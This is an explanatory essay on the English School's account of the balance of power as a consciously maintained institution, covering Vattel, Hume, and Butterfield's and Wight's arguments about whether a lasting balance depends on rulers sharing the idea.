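# The Balance of Power as a Consciously Maintained Institution: The English School View

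## What the balance of power is, and who the English School were

The balance of power is a condition among independent states in which none can dominate the others and dictate to them. The phrase also refers to the policy of maintaining that condition. European statesmen have argued about the balance of power for more than 350 years, and it is central to International Relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. From the late 1950s, a group of scholars in Britain, known as the English School, treated relations among states as a kind of society with its own customs and rules. Three of them wrote at length about the balance: Herbert Butterfield (1900–1979), a Cambridge historian; Martin Wight (1913–1972), who taught at the London School of Economics; and Hedley Bull (1932–1985), an Australian who came under Wight's influence there. Each held a version of the view that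 a balance lasts only where the people who govern states share an idea of it and work to maintain it. A competing body of theory, much of it American, holds that balances form out of rivalry alone, whatever rulers believe.

### Four states and no government

Suppose four neighbouring states, A, B, C and D, have military strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10. No government stands above them, a condition scholars call anarchy. Paul Viotti and Mark Kauppi explain in the textbook chapter *Realism* that the term refers to the absence of any legitimate authority above states and doesn't imply violence or chaos. Anarchy is compatible with trade, treaties and long periods of peace, but if A attacks D, D has no police to call.

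The four states form a states-system if they deal with one another enough that each must take the others into account. Four islands whose inhabitants had never heard of one another would also live in anarchy, but they would not form a states-system, and it would make little sense to speak of a balance of power between them.

If A conquers D and takes over its strength, A has 50, and B and C together have 50. If A then takes C, it has 70 against B's 30, and B stays independent mostly because A allows it. A has become a hegemon, a state strong enough to lead or dominate the others in its system. If A absorbs B as well, only one state remains and the states-system ends in universal empire. Rome is the usual example, and already was in the eighteenth century, when Vattel wrote that the rulers of the ancient Mediterranean would not have fallen into servitude one after another if they had acted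 together to watch Rome and check its encroachments.

The numbers are a convenience. Even realists, the theorists who put power and self-interest at the centre of politics, disagree about what power is, and nobody has a settled way of adding warships to tax revenue and good generals. Real governments have to guess at their neighbours' strength, and sometimes guess badly.

### Vattel's definition

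In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel defined the political balance, or equilibrium of power, as an arrangement in which "no one potentate be able absolutely to predominate, and prescribe laws to the others". This definition does not require the states to be equal. In the example, A is twice as strong as C and four times as strong as D, but it cannot prescribe laws to anyone as long as the other three, with a combined strength of 60, are willing to act together against it.

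Vattel granted that near-equal strength among states would be the surest safeguard, and mentioned a scheme of that kind attributed to Henry IV of France. But no one could have carried it out without injustice and violence, since it required weakening the larger states. It also would not have lasted, because commerce, industry and military skill would soon have made some states stronger than others, and in a Europe of hereditary monarchies a single marriage or death could transfer a whole kingdom to another ruler. Vattel preferred a plan he thought simpler and fairer, in which the weaker states form confederacies against the strongest.

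The security of such an arrangement depends on more than the total. A nineteenth-century article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *Balance of Power*, set Vattel's definition beside that of Friedrich Gentz, a German political writer who published a book on the European balance in 1806. Gentz held that no state may become able to coerce all the others together. A passes this test, with 40 against 60. He added a stricter condition for a system that is to survive without constant danger and violent shocks: any majority of the other members, if not a single one of them, should be able to restrain an offender. The example fails this condition. B and C together have 50 and can restrain A, but B and D only match it, and C and D fall well short. The others therefore cannot restrain A without B. If B stays out, or if A buys B off with a promise of C's territory, the balance fails even though the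 distribution of strength has not changed.

Vattel saw this weakness. He wrote that confederacies would be a sure method if all princes understood their true interests. In practice, powerful rulers are good at winning allies, and a prince who is greedy or badly advised by his ministers may help the power that will later swallow him or his successors. Even when arithmetic shows that resistance is possible, B may not resist, and the dispute between the English School and its opponents is largely about what would lead B to do so.

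### A distribution, a policy and a shared practice

The phrase "balance of power" is itself part of the difficulty. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, complain that it blends the descriptive and the normative, suggesting both a state of affairs towards which international life always tends and one that right-thinking statesmen must be alert to preserve. If the tendency were wholly reliable, statesmen would not need to be alert. It helps to distinguish three uses of the phrase.

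The phrase "balance of power" can describe a distribution of power, such as the 40, 30, 20 and 10 in our example. Whether that description is true does not depend on whether the four governments have noticed. The phrase can also refer to a policy. B follows a balance-of-power policy, or balances, when it arms or allies to stop another power, here A, from becoming dominant. B can do this alone and for purely selfish reasons. Finally, the phrase can name a practice that several states share. The rulers of B, C and D, and to some degree those of A, then all know the idea, expect one another to act on it, and appeal to it in their quarrels. They also expect a ruler who disregards it to explain why.

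All three uses appear within a page or two of Vattel. His definition describes a distribution of power, while his praise of England, which he thought had "the glory of holding the political balance", concerns a policy. He traced the idea of the balance to something wider, the habits European states had formed in dealing with one another. Europe had once been a collection of separate states whose rulers seldom looked beyond their own affairs. By his day sovereigns followed every event abroad, kept resident ministers at one another's courts and negotiated constantly, so that Europe had become "a kind of republic" whose independent members united to maintain order and liberty.

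The practice Vattel described also had limits. Growth in a neighbour's power did not by itself give a right to attack it, since a ruler who governs well or lawfully inherits a province has injured nobody. There had to be signs of a will to oppress as well as the means. Vattel expressed the rule mathematically. If *p* is the probability that a neighbour will do harm and *h* is the size of that harm, the right to act in advance grows with *p* × *h*, so a modest chance of conquest may justify steps that the near-certainty of a slight loss does not. States could lawfully form alliances, or grant trade privileges that excluded the feared state, at any time. These are norms, meaning rules that the parties regard as binding, so a breach calls for a justification.

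Vattel did not think such rules made rulers wise. When Charles II of Spain left his throne to a French prince, the Duke of Anjou, other powers fought to keep the duke from taking it. Half a century later, Vattel judged that they had been too suspicious. A chapter in *Concepts and Contexts of Vattel's Political and Legal Thought* presents him as doubting that wars for the balance would reliably limit war, since they make war a regular instrument of policy.

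The Utrecht settlement of 1713, which ended most of the fighting over Spain, wrote the balance of power into treaties. *The Balance of Power in International Law* (1979) points to the Anglo-Spanish treaty of July 1713 and to the renunciations by which the French and Spanish Bourbons gave up their claims to each other's thrones. The law that Parliament renewed every year to authorise Britain's standing army also included the phrase "balance of power" from 1726 until 1867.

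Official language of this sort is good evidence that rulers had a common vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the idea restrained them. Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, argues that scholars have mostly treated the balance as a tool of analysis and neglected its long history as a phrase diplomats used to win political arguments. In his account, it became public enough to use in political controversies only in the mid-seventeenth century. A minister who invoked the balance may have believed in it, or may have used it to make what he wanted anyway sound respectable. Even in the second case, the appeal would have been useless unless his audience gave the idea some weight.

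### What keeps a balance going

The American political scientist Inis Claude offered the classification that best frames the dispute. In *Power and International Relations* (1962), he sorted theories of the balance into automatic, semi-automatic and manually operated types, according to what maintains the balance in each theory. Claude (1989) recalled in *The balance of power revisited* that he had also compared the balance with world government and with collective security, under which all states pledge to act together against any aggressor, and had given the balance "a mixed review".

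In an automatic theory, no state has to want a balance for one to form. State A expands because it can, and states B and C resist because they fear for themselves, though either might gladly dominate the system if it had the chance. The selfish efforts of all three produce an equilibrium, much as buyers and sellers produce a market price without aiming to. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* appeared in 1979, is the best-known later exponent of this view.

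In a semi-automatic theory, most states behave as in the automatic version, but one state, the "holder of the balance", stands apart from their quarrels and joins the weaker side. Only the holder needs a deliberate policy of balancing. Suppose C is an island with a strong navy and no wish for land on the continent. It joins B while A is ahead, and it would join A if B ever overtook it. Vattel gave this role to England, whose wealth and fleets had great influence but, he thought, alarmed nobody because the English seemed "cured of the rage for conquest".

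A manually operated balance depends on statesmen in general. Their skill and steady attention produce the equilibrium, and it decays when they become careless or incompetent. Vattel's advice that princes stay watchful and form confederacies in time fits this type. His book therefore contains both a semi-automatic and a manual account, and he does not seem to have seen any conflict between them.

Butterfield, Wight and Bull are closest to the manual type, but their account of the balance requires a shared idea as well as intention. B's ministers might deliberately resist A out of fear for B, without thinking of C or the system as a whole. That would be manual operation of a sort, but it would require no common belief. Of the three English School writers, Bull made the further requirement most explicit. He counted the balance as an institution, by which he meant a set of habits and practices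 shaped towards common goals.

### The British Committee

The three men developed these views in a small discussion group called the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics. Hall (2002), in *History, Christianity and diplomacy*, recounts how Kenneth Thompson offered Butterfield the money for it in 1958 on behalf of the Rockefeller Foundation. Butterfield's earliest colleagues were Wight, the historian Desmond Williams and Wight's friend Donald MacKinnon. Butterfield wanted the group to study ethics and "whether policy can be more than hand-to-mouth", and he kept out diplomatic historians who would not question current assumptions. Coral Bell, who belonged from 1965 to 1977, remembers in *Remembering Hedley* that usually about eight people met, on two or three weekends a year, in an Oxford or Cambridge college. They spent more time on Thucydides, Hobbes and Kant than on current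 events in Moscow and Washington. Butterfield and Wight edited twelve of the early papers as *Diplomatic Investigations* (1966), in which each of them has an essay entitled "The Balance of Power". An unfriendly critic who thought the group should close down later gave it the name "English School", which Bell found an odd label for the "defiantly Australian" Bull.

### The question

Few people on either side would deny that frightened states sometimes combine against a strong one. They disagree about whether a lasting balance of power needs people who believe in it. *Balance of Power*, an article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, describes the principle as so close to common sense that it could hardly escape notice wherever states can observe and attack each other. But it distinguishes the European system from the "momentary efforts and loose confederacies" by which all nations, and even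 "the rudest tribes", had occasionally pulled down a common enemy. According to the article, modern Europe differed because its governments habitually watched for distant dangers in peacetime and applied the same principle year after year. An automatic theorist can reply that this habit is only what fear produces when the same rivals face each other for long enough. Butterfield, Wight and Bull thought the habit rested on an idea that people had to hold in common and could lose.

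## Butterfield: the balance as an idea that Europeans had to learn

Herbert Butterfield made his name with *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), an attack on historians who arranged the past as a story of progress towards the present. Hall explains that one error Butterfield had in mind was tracing a modern idea such as liberty back to a single earlier figure such as Martin Luther. Butterfield brought the same suspicion to his essay on the balance of power for *Diplomatic Investigations* (1966). He treated the balance as an idea with a history, and refused to attribute it to earlier ages merely because their rulers had sometimes acted as though they held it.

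Butterfield argued that the idea of a balance of power was missing from the ancient world and that modern Europeans worked it out by reflecting on their own experience. *Herbert Butterfield, the English School and the civilizing virtues of diplomacy* (Sharp, 2003) recounts his argument that the balance acquired a "conscious formulation" as sovereigns and their advisers gradually took a "more enlightened view" of their interests, giving up some immediate gains for long-term advantage. Sharp also quotes a letter in which Butterfield wrote that before the eighteenth century we see only "certain ingenious diplomatic moves" that remind a modern reader of the balance of power.

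Butterfield found an early glimpse of the idea in Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman who died in 1626. Bacon had advised princes to "keep due sentinel" over their neighbours, a phrase that the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 still quoted in its account of the doctrine. Butterfield took from him a picture of nervous tension in which principalities distrust one another, each watches every move the others make, diplomacy is constant, and the whole still serves peace. Butterfield thought that François Fénelon (1651–1715), a French archbishop and tutor to a grandson of Louis XIV, was the most important person in turning such watchfulness into a doctrine. According to the blog IR Folks from Times Past (2013), Fénelon saw the balance as a necessary support of order and justice among nations. A ruler who believes this has a reason to care about the balance even when his own frontier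 is safe.

In Butterfield's account, by the eighteenth century educated Europeans pictured the continent as a field of forces in which any shift concerned everyone. A minister in Lisbon had cause to worry if a province in Italy changed hands, even if no army threatened Portugal. This idea is much more abstract than fear of a strong neighbour, and Butterfield didn't think people would arrive at it unaided. He held that people have to contrive an international order, which is not "a thing bestowed by nature", and give it the kind of loyalty they give to their countries. Without that loyalty, a ruler may earnestly wish to apply the rules of the balance and find that they have become irrelevant.

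The passage on Bacon could also be read as a claim that mutual suspicion produces peace by itself. Sharp rejects this reading because he takes the word "still" to mean "even so", which would mean that the system serves peace despite the tension. One adverb is not much evidence, but what Butterfield wrote about contrivance and loyalty supports Sharp's reading.

### What the idea asked of rulers

Sharp reduces the essay's policy advice to two rules, to act with restraint and to ally with others against those who do not. Unrestrained rulers will eventually bring disaster on themselves, and may bring it on everyone if others fail to ally against them.

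Butterfield gave more detail in a companion essay on diplomacy in the same volume. Sharp, in *The English School, Herbert Butterfield and Diplomacy* (2002), lists the essay's maxims. Victors should not exploit a victory too far, since an enemy may later become an ally. Nobody should trust a power's virtue to restrain it when it can misbehave with impunity. A government needs arms for bargaining as well as for fighting.

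The advice to spare a beaten enemy follows from arithmetic, though it may also look like generosity. Suppose again that states A, B, C and D have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and that B, C and D defeat A and divide its 40 in proportion to their own strength. B now has 50, C about 33 and D about 17. B equals the other two combined, which is a stronger position than A held. If the victors instead take only 10 from A and divide it in the same way, B has 35 and faces a possible coalition of 65. A survives with 30, so C and D can ally with it if B becomes the next danger.

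Butterfield thought the Western allies had made this mistake with Germany. In a passage a Mises Daily reviewer quotes, he wondered whether Russia was so much more virtuous than Germany that it was worth tens of millions of lives, in two wars, to give Russia a hold over central Europe that Germany had never possessed.

The same reasoning called for diplomats capable of detachment. In his early study of Napoleon's diplomacy between 1806 and 1808, Butterfield described how Metternich, Austria's representative in Paris, worked diligently for an alliance with Napoleon while loathing him and expecting the great powers to combine against him one day. Butterfield admired this detachment, but in the book's closing pages he worried that such men resembled financial giants, speculating over the heads of the farmers and workers whose lives were at stake.

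### Hume's ancient examples

The best-known case against Butterfield's history is David Hume's *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), written two centuries before Butterfield's essay. Hume asks whether the idea is modern or only the phrase, and he thought the Greeks had plainly known the idea. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won at Leuctra, then immediately switched to the losing side. The Athenians claimed to act out of generosity but were really jealous of the winners. Alcibiades advised a Persian governor to back the weaker party in every Greek quarrel, and Hume believed this policy prolonged the Persian empire by nearly a century. After Alexander the Great died, his generals divided his conquests. When one of them, Antigonus, threatened to reunite the empire, the others combined and beat him at Ipsus, and the separate kingdoms lasted for several ages. Hume concluded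 that the maxim rests so much on "common sense and obvious reasoning" that the ancients could not have missed it altogether.

He knew that historians explained the Greek wars differently, as contests of emulation in which each city wanted the honour of leading the rest. He compared the habit to ostracism, the Athenian practice of expelling any citizen whose fame or power exceeded everyone else's. The motive didn't matter for his purposes, because whether the Greeks acted from envy or from prudence, he wrote, "the effects were alike", and every leading state faced a confederacy against it.

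A defender of Butterfield can answer that jealousy of a rival and a doctrine about the whole system would lead a state to act differently. Jealousy gives Athens no reason to stop once Sparta is defeated, or to refuse supremacy if the chance comes. A doctrine of the balance applies to Athens's own power as much as to Sparta's.

The best evidence for this answer comes from later in Hume's own essay, where he discusses Britain's wars with France. He considered those wars just, and perhaps necessary, but thought the British had fought them in "the ancient Greek spirit of jealous emulation" and had lacked the prudence of modern politics. In his view, they could have had the peace terms of 1697 in 1692, those of Utrecht in 1708, and those of 1748 in 1743. He blamed British vehemence for more than half the fighting and all of the public debt. Here jealousy and prudence had very different effects.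 Charette, in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, objects to the habit of treating Hume as an early spokesman for a universal, scientific theory of the balance, and argues that his defence of it is inseparable from his criticism of commercial warfare. Hume's complaints about Britain fit her reading better than his remark about effects does.

Rome was a harder case for Hume because no general alliance formed against it, although its ambition was open and its conquests rapid. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral in the war between Rome and Hannibal until Hannibal was winning, and then allied with the apparent victor. Massinissa of Numidia and Attalus of Pergamon helped Rome and, in Hume's phrase, were "forging their own chains". Hume was still more struck that no ancient author had criticised these policies. Princes may misjudge events in any age, but historians know the outcome and ought to judge better,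 so Hume concluded from their silence that the maxim was not familiar.

He found one exception. Hiero, king of Syracuse, was Rome's ally, yet he sent help to Carthage when its mercenaries revolted, because he thought his own safety required Carthage to survive. The Greek historian Polybius praised him and added a general rule that nobody should let one state gain so much power that its neighbours cannot defend their rights against it. Polybius stated the doctrine clearly more than eighteen centuries before Fénelon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ancient world lacked the idea.

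Butterfield's claim therefore needs narrowing. At least one ancient writer had the idea, and perhaps one ancient king, but Hume's Roman evidence suggests that rulers did not share it or expect one another to act on it. The narrower claim is enough for Butterfield's purpose, because a king who understands the balance can send help to Carthage on his own but can't organise a coalition if his neighbours don't understand it too.

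### Sin, righteousness and limited war

Butterfield was a Methodist and for some years a lay preacher, and his political thinking began from original sin. He saw human nature as weak and easily tempted, though not wholly depraved. Hall contrasts him on this point with the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who put more weight on the lust for power. Butterfield explained international conduct with an example from college life. A student who would normally behave well might steal a valuable manuscript from a library that left it unguarded. In the same way, a government might seize territory if nobody stood in its way. On this view, good order depends on arrangements that limit temptation. A. E. Campbell, in an encyclopaedia article, similarly compares the balance of power to the checks and balances within a government, since both restrain people whom power might otherwise tempt.

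Good intentions are therefore no substitute for a counterweight. In the 1950s Butterfield warned that if communism collapsed and left the United States as a single giant, and the Americans and British then decided to tolerate only one kind of democracy, nobody could tell the result from a plan for Anglo-American domination. As Sharp explains in *Virtue unrestrained*, Butterfield believed that states seeking hegemony usually provoke costly wars against themselves. He also believed that even a virtuous state that achieved hegemony would become self-righteous and reduce human freedom by imposing its values on others.

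Butterfield disliked crusades for the same reason. He learned from the older diplomacy that no state can have absolute security, that former enemies need forgiveness, and that the diplomatic system must have room for every state whatever its regime. Wars fought on these assumptions can end in a bargain because the enemy is seen as a rival who has gone too far, whereas it is much harder to bargain with an enemy one has declared evil. Butterfield held that the peacemakers of 1919 had abandoned these lessons. Hall and Tim Dunne write in their introduction to the new edition of *Diplomatic Investigations* that he blamed ideological causes, including communism and Wilson's liberalism, for the frequency and brutality of modern war.

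The difficult case is Nazi Germany. A columnist for the Mises Institute, who is broadly sympathetic to Butterfield, asks whether a war of annihilation had not become necessary once Hitler was in power. Butterfield himself argued that the Allies should have made peace with the Nazis as soon as the Soviet Union became the greater threat, and left the two "rascals" to fight without letting either triumph. Sharp finds this surprisingly insensitive to the practical difficulties and moral implications. It is also unclear how any outside power could have kept two such enemies evenly matched. Under the doctrine, statesmen should oppose whoever threatens to dominate, but they must judge for themselves who that is, and a mistake about Hitler would have had very serious consequences.

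Butterfield didn't apply the balance consistently either. He condemned nuclear deterrence and thought that states should destroy their nuclear weapons, unilaterally if necessary. Sharp can't reconcile this with the rest of Butterfield's advice, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a state that disarmed alone would be relying on its rivals' virtue.

### How much the history proves

Butterfield's dating of the idea holds up fairly well. Andersen, who traces the concept to a republican tradition in English domestic politics, dates the start of its public use somewhat earlier than Butterfield's letter allows, but still places it in modern Europe.

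But we cannot tell from an idea's age whether the thing it describes depends on it. Blood circulated before William Harvey explained how. A theorist who thinks the balance forms automatically can accept every date in Butterfield's essay and still say that Fénelon described what frightened states had always done. Butterfield's own account partly supports this objection. If Europeans learned the idea by reflecting on experience, they must already have had some experience of balancing, and those "ingenious diplomatic moves" came before the doctrine.

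He could reply that he was concerned with how a balance lasts, whatever first produced it. He explains religious and political toleration in England in this way. It grew out of a shared determination not to repeat the civil war, rather than from a Whig or Tory victory, and people who had come to value peace above victory then kept it going. The balance of power may have a similar history, in which conflict produced the practice and belief preserved it. To show this, however, Butterfield would have needed cases in which the balance failed because belief in it had lapsed. The settlement of 1919 is his main candidate, but the war that followed twenty years later has many other explanations. Sharp reports Dunne's complaint that the maxims are vague, empirically questionable and unsupported by specific examples, and adds that Butterfield seems to have deduced them from a few propositions about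 states and human nature. Hume, who lived in the supposed golden age of the doctrine, doubted that it had much more practical authority over rulers in his day than in antiquity.

The argument is strongest on self-restraint. Fear is enough to explain why B, C and D combine against A, and it can even explain why C and D would object to breaking A up, since they can see that B would end up with half of everything. Fear explains less well why B would hold back when it could take the larger share and get away with it. If the idea of a balance has an influence of its own, that influence should show in the conduct of the state with the most to gain from ignoring it.

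## Wight: nine meanings of the balance, and the common culture beneath it

Butterfield asked when Europeans acquired the idea of a balance of power. In an essay in the same volume, Martin Wight identified nine meanings that they gave it. He was an unusual theorist of power, an Anglican of strong and unorthodox convictions who registered as a conscientious objector in the Second World War. Hall (2006), in *The International Thought of Martin Wight*, quotes his hope for a kind of politics that "made power an instrument and not an end". Wight published little, and colleagues assembled several of his books after his death.

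### Nine senses of one phrase

Wight, in *A Política do Poder*, the Portuguese edition of his book *Power Politics*, counts five or perhaps seven senses of "balance of power" and illustrates them with the words of kings, ministers and generals. His 1966 essay divides them more finely:

1. An even distribution of power. Machiavelli had this in mind when he wrote that Italy was in a way balanced before the French invaded in 1494.
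2. The principle that there should be an even distribution. Catherine the Great of Russia assured George III of Britain that she never watched with indifference when a European state grew or shrank substantially.
3. The existing distribution, whatever it is. In 1951 an Admiralty spokesman told the House of Commons that the balance of naval power had turned sharply against Britain in ten years.
4. The principle that great powers should make equal gains at the expense of the weak. Russia, Prussia and Austria followed it in 1772, when each took a share of Poland.
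5. The principle that our side should have a margin of strength, in case power becomes unevenly distributed. After 1947 the United States wanted to restore a balance against the Soviet Union and also, as John Foster Dulles put it, to negotiate from a position of strength.
6. With the verb "to hold", a special role in keeping the distribution even. Lord Palmerston told William IV in 1832 that Britain held the balance between France and the three eastern powers, since neither side would attack the other if Britain might join the defence.
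7. Also with "to hold", a special advantage in the existing distribution. In 1704 an English politician rejoiced that the victory at Blenheim had put the balance of Europe in Queen Anne's hands, by which he meant that England had become the strongest power.
8. Predominance. Kaiser Wilhelm II informed the British foreign secretary in 1901 that the balance of power in Europe was himself.
9. An inherent tendency of international politics to produce an even distribution. Rousseau thought that the European balance existed whether or not anyone was aware of it, and could maintain itself without help.

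Two of Wight's nine meanings, an even distribution of power and the existing distribution, are descriptions. The principle of even distribution is a prescription for every state, and the principle of equal gains is one that benefits strong states at the expense of weak ones such as Poland. The margin of strength, the special advantage and predominance all favour one side. The special role of holding the balance is partly a description and partly a set of duties. Only the inherent tendency towards an even distribution is an automatic mechanism in Inis Claude's sense.

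### How one sense turns into another

Few speakers keep to one meaning for long, and Wight noticed that the grammar often changes with the meaning. When "the balance" means an even distribution of power, it is usually the object of a verb, as when statesmen preserve, upset or restore it. When it means simply the current distribution, it tends to be the subject, as in "the balance has shifted", with no mention of anyone shifting it.

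In July 1940 the British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, tried to persuade Stalin that Germany's victories endangered both Britain and the Soviet Union, and that the two should work together to restore the European balance. Stalin answered that the so-called balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would do whatever was necessary to prevent its return. Cripps was appealing to the principle that power should be evenly distributed, but Stalin took him to mean the particular distribution that had suited Britain. States that gain from a distribution of power generally call it a true balance, a description the losing states have little reason to accept.

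The demand for a margin of strength causes a different problem. Norman Angell, a British writer against war, remembered hearing the young Winston Churchill declare that peace depended on the British navy staying stronger than the German one. Angell asked him a question that Wight considered unanswerable. If both governments followed Churchill's rule, each would need to be stronger than the other, which is impossible. Both could sincerely say that they wanted only a balance and still go on building ships indefinitely.

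The meaning of the verb "to hold" can shift in the same way. A state that holds the balance is supposed to keep the others even, but it may care more about its own position. Continental governments complained that Britain held the balance in Europe while building a colonial and naval hegemony to which it refused to apply the principle. The phrase had come to mean the opposite of an even distribution by 1797, when General Bonaparte told the French government that France held the balance of Europe and would tip it as it pleased.

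This matters because people have both credited the balance with keeping the peace and blamed it for war. In *Deconstructing the balance of power* (1989), Richard Little writes that many liberals in 1919 thought European statesmen had caused the First World War by pursuing a balance. One of them, C. Delisle Burns, predicted a more devastating war because the Treaty of Versailles embodied the same principle. A defender of the balance can reply that war came because Germany threatened to overturn an even distribution of power. Both might be right if the rival alliances went to war because each wanted a margin of power over the other.

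An even distribution of power does not guarantee peace either. Wight distinguished a multiple balance, in which several great powers change partners freely, from a simple balance between two camps, comparing the first to a merry-go-round and the second to a see-saw. Under the multiple balance of the eighteenth century, Austria was Britain's ally in 1718, its opponent in 1725, its ally again in 1740 and its opponent again in 1756. Europe moved to a simple balance when France and Russia allied in 1892 against Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and again when Germany and Italy formed the Axis in 1936. Wight associated simple balances with arms races and repeated crises, and both of these simple balances ended in general war. The multiple balance did not prevent war, but it made permanent hostile blocs less likely.

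The inherent tendency, if it exists, is a tendency in how power is distributed, and it doesn't imply peace. Michael Rostovtzeff, a historian of the ancient world whom Wight quotes, thought that the balance among the Greek states had produced almost uninterrupted war. Someone who says "the balance keeps the peace" could mean that equal strength deters attack, that the superiority of their own side deters it, or that rulers who accept a common principle restrain themselves. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others, and the English School depends most on the claim about rulers.

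### A tendency that needs people

Wight took the automatic tendency seriously. In *Power Politics* he agreed with Hume that balancing is common sense, an application of the law of self-preservation. If one of three powers attacks another, the third cannot safely let the victim be crushed. But Wight added that the third power will act on this only if it takes a long view. He thought the balance that happens in politics could not be separated from the balance that politicians make happen, and he cited the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's remark that no political law enforces itself.

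His example is Mussolini in 1940. Germany's conquest of western Europe put Italy as well as Britain in mortal danger, and Italy could have joined Britain and the exiled governments to counterbalance Germany. Mussolini instead entered the war on Germany's side, and Italy ended it occupied and ruined. He detested Britain, assumed it would lose and saw a chance of quick gains from France. He was also balancing to some extent, since he attacked southern France partly to win enough prestige to deal with Hitler as an equal.

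Wight concluded from cases like this that the law of the balance holds for states in proportion to their strength, confidence and internal cohesion. Corrupt and weak states, especially those under a despot or a small clique, tend to drift towards the dominant power. Popular states without great social divisions tend to move away from it, whether their governments are democratic or dictatorial. In the example of four states with strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10, whether B resists A would depend on what sort of state B is, which we cannot infer from the numbers.

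This is an important concession within an automatic theory, but it does not yet require any common belief. A cohesive B might resist A without caring about the system. Wight goes further because of what he thought the balance meant in European public life.

### An unwritten constitution

In the eighteenth century, Wight wrote, people usually spoke of the balance as if it were in some way the unwritten constitution of international society. Edmund Burke called it the customary law of Europe and thought earlier disputes had only been about how far the scales should tilt. Governments kept putting the phrase into treaties until Bismarck's time, and some jurists held that international law could not exist without a balance. This is plausible, because under anarchy a state that could defeat all the others together would obey the law only when it chose to. In Wight's view the Concert of Europe,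 the great powers' loose system of consultation in the nineteenth century, was in its origin and essence an agreement based on the principle of the balance.

Wight's essay "Western Values in International Relations", also from 1966, explicitly connects the balance with international society. He counts the conscious maintenance of the balance, for the sake of the members' independence, among the signs that such a society exists, along with diplomacy and international law. He thought all of these presuppose some common social consciousness. A balance that arose from fear alone would not be such a sign, even if it distributed power evenly.

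Wight returned to the subject in "The Balance of Power and International Order" (1973). According to Molloy (2003), in *The Realist Logic of International Society*, the essay describes the League of Nations as an attempt to make the old balance "more rational, more reliable, and therefore more effectively preventive". Woodrow Wilson, however, believed he was abolishing the balance, which he called "the great game, now for ever discredited" (quoted in Little 2007, *The Balance of Power in International Relations*).

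In the short biography *Martin Wight*, Hall sees a marked change of method in Wight's late essays of 1972 and 1973. They follow themes through time and with more nuance than his lectures of the 1950s, which sorted thinkers into categories, sometimes forcing them to fit.

The behaviour of states that broke the constitution gives it some support. According to Wight, dominant powers always reject the balance and usually offer some ideal of unity in its place. Hitler said in 1941 that what Britain called the balance of power was merely the disintegration of Europe. After the defeat at Stalingrad, German propaganda began to appeal to the balance against Russia. Napoleon, in exile on St Helena, sometimes claimed that his policy had served it. Both must have expected somebody to care about the balance, but appeals made after defeat are poor evidence that it had restrained them while they were winning.

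Wight also recognized that a constitution of this kind survives only if someone will fight for it. In "Western Values" he discussed Burke's writings against the French Revolution, which called for war to keep the old rules of legitimacy unchanged. The rules later changed but did not dissolve. Wight suggested that the people who died to prevent any change had made possible a change "within limits that posterity can accept".

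### Common culture and universal empire

If the balance is a constitution, it needs a community that recognises it. The papers in *Systems of States* (1977) compare the modern European system with those of ancient Greece and of China before unification. Wight concluded that a states-system will not form without some cultural unity among its members.

Ordinary diplomacy shows why. A government that sends an envoy to a rival must trust that the rival will not kill him. If two rulers swear to a treaty, each must believe that the other feels bound by the oath. A conference needs a common language and some agreement about who may attend. Neighbours with nothing in common may fight and trade, but they will find it hard to build a coalition against a distant danger. Wight was less sure how much the members of a system had to share. A code about war, hostages and the safety of envoys might be enough,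 or they might also need a common religion or outlook. He left the question open, and three systems are too few to settle it.

Wight's claim also risks becoming circular. If a states-system must by definition have regular diplomacy and agreed rules, the definition already includes some common culture. The claim is more informative if a states-system requires only that independent states have to take each other into account. It could then be false, since powers with very different cultures might do so for centuries.

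Most of the states-systems Wight knew of had ended in universal empire, and he wondered whether this was their usual fate. In *Power Politics*, he suggested that a law of the concentration of power may work more slowly than the law of the balance and finally overcome it. His main examples were China before the Han empire and the Greek world before Rome. He also noted that the number of great powers fell as international society spread from Europe to the rest of the world.

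*Systems of States* gives a mechanism for this. Molloy summarises Wight's analysis of "triangles", in which three powers or groups of powers predominate. If A and B combine to defeat C in an open system, a new power D may enter from outside and form another triangle with the survivors. In a closed system, A and B cooperate uneasily and then fight each other, and the winner has no equal left. A balance among three therefore lasts only while the two allies refrain from destroying the third, or while new powers keep arriving from outside. Vattel's account required weak states to combine against the strong one, but did not require this restraint.

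The British historian Geoffrey Barraclough argued that the balance was peculiar to Europe and that preponderant powers were the rule elsewhere. Wight called this a gross simplification and listed balances on other continents. North America had one for two hundred years before the United States became predominant, India for a hundred years before the British did, and China for a hundred years before Japan destroyed it. These examples are evidence against Barraclough's claim, but they also fit the slower law fairly well, because all three balances gave way to a preponderant power or a conqueror. Africa fits it less well, because Wight thought French and British power had finally reached a balance there.

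Cultural unity may be necessary for a lasting balance, but it is not sufficient. The Greeks had a common language and common gods, and Rome absorbed them anyway. Butterfield could reply that the Greeks lacked the doctrine of the balance, and Wight would have supported him. Little notes that Wight, in *Systems of States*, sides with Butterfield against Hume on whether the ancient world knew the balance of power, and attributes the disagreement to their different conceptions of the balance. But Europe had both the culture and the doctrine, and Wight judged that the European balance, taken by itself, was exhausted by the end of the Second World War. On his evidence, a shared idea may prolong a balance for several centuries without making it permanent.

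### Three traditions on the balance

Wight is now best known for lectures he first gave in Chicago in 1956–57, while standing in for the realist Hans Morgenthau, and then repeated in London, where Bull attended them. In them he divided Western thought about international relations into realist, rationalist and revolutionist traditions, which he also named after Machiavelli, Grotius and Kant. Realists regard power as the decisive fact of politics. Rationalists think states form a society with laws and customs, and need cooperation to survive. Revolutionists put the community of all human beings above states and want to remake the system in its name.

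Molloy describes how each tradition views the balance differently. Rationalists see a reasonable pursuit of equilibrium, which stabilizes the system by distributing power widely. Realists look at who benefits, and see satisfied powers defending the current distribution while dissatisfied ones try to change it. Revolutionists think that talk of a balance only confirms the authority of the satisfied powers, and that a new regime unhappy with its position will become more hostile each time someone tells it the balance is just. Stalin's answer to Cripps combined the realist and revolutionist readings.

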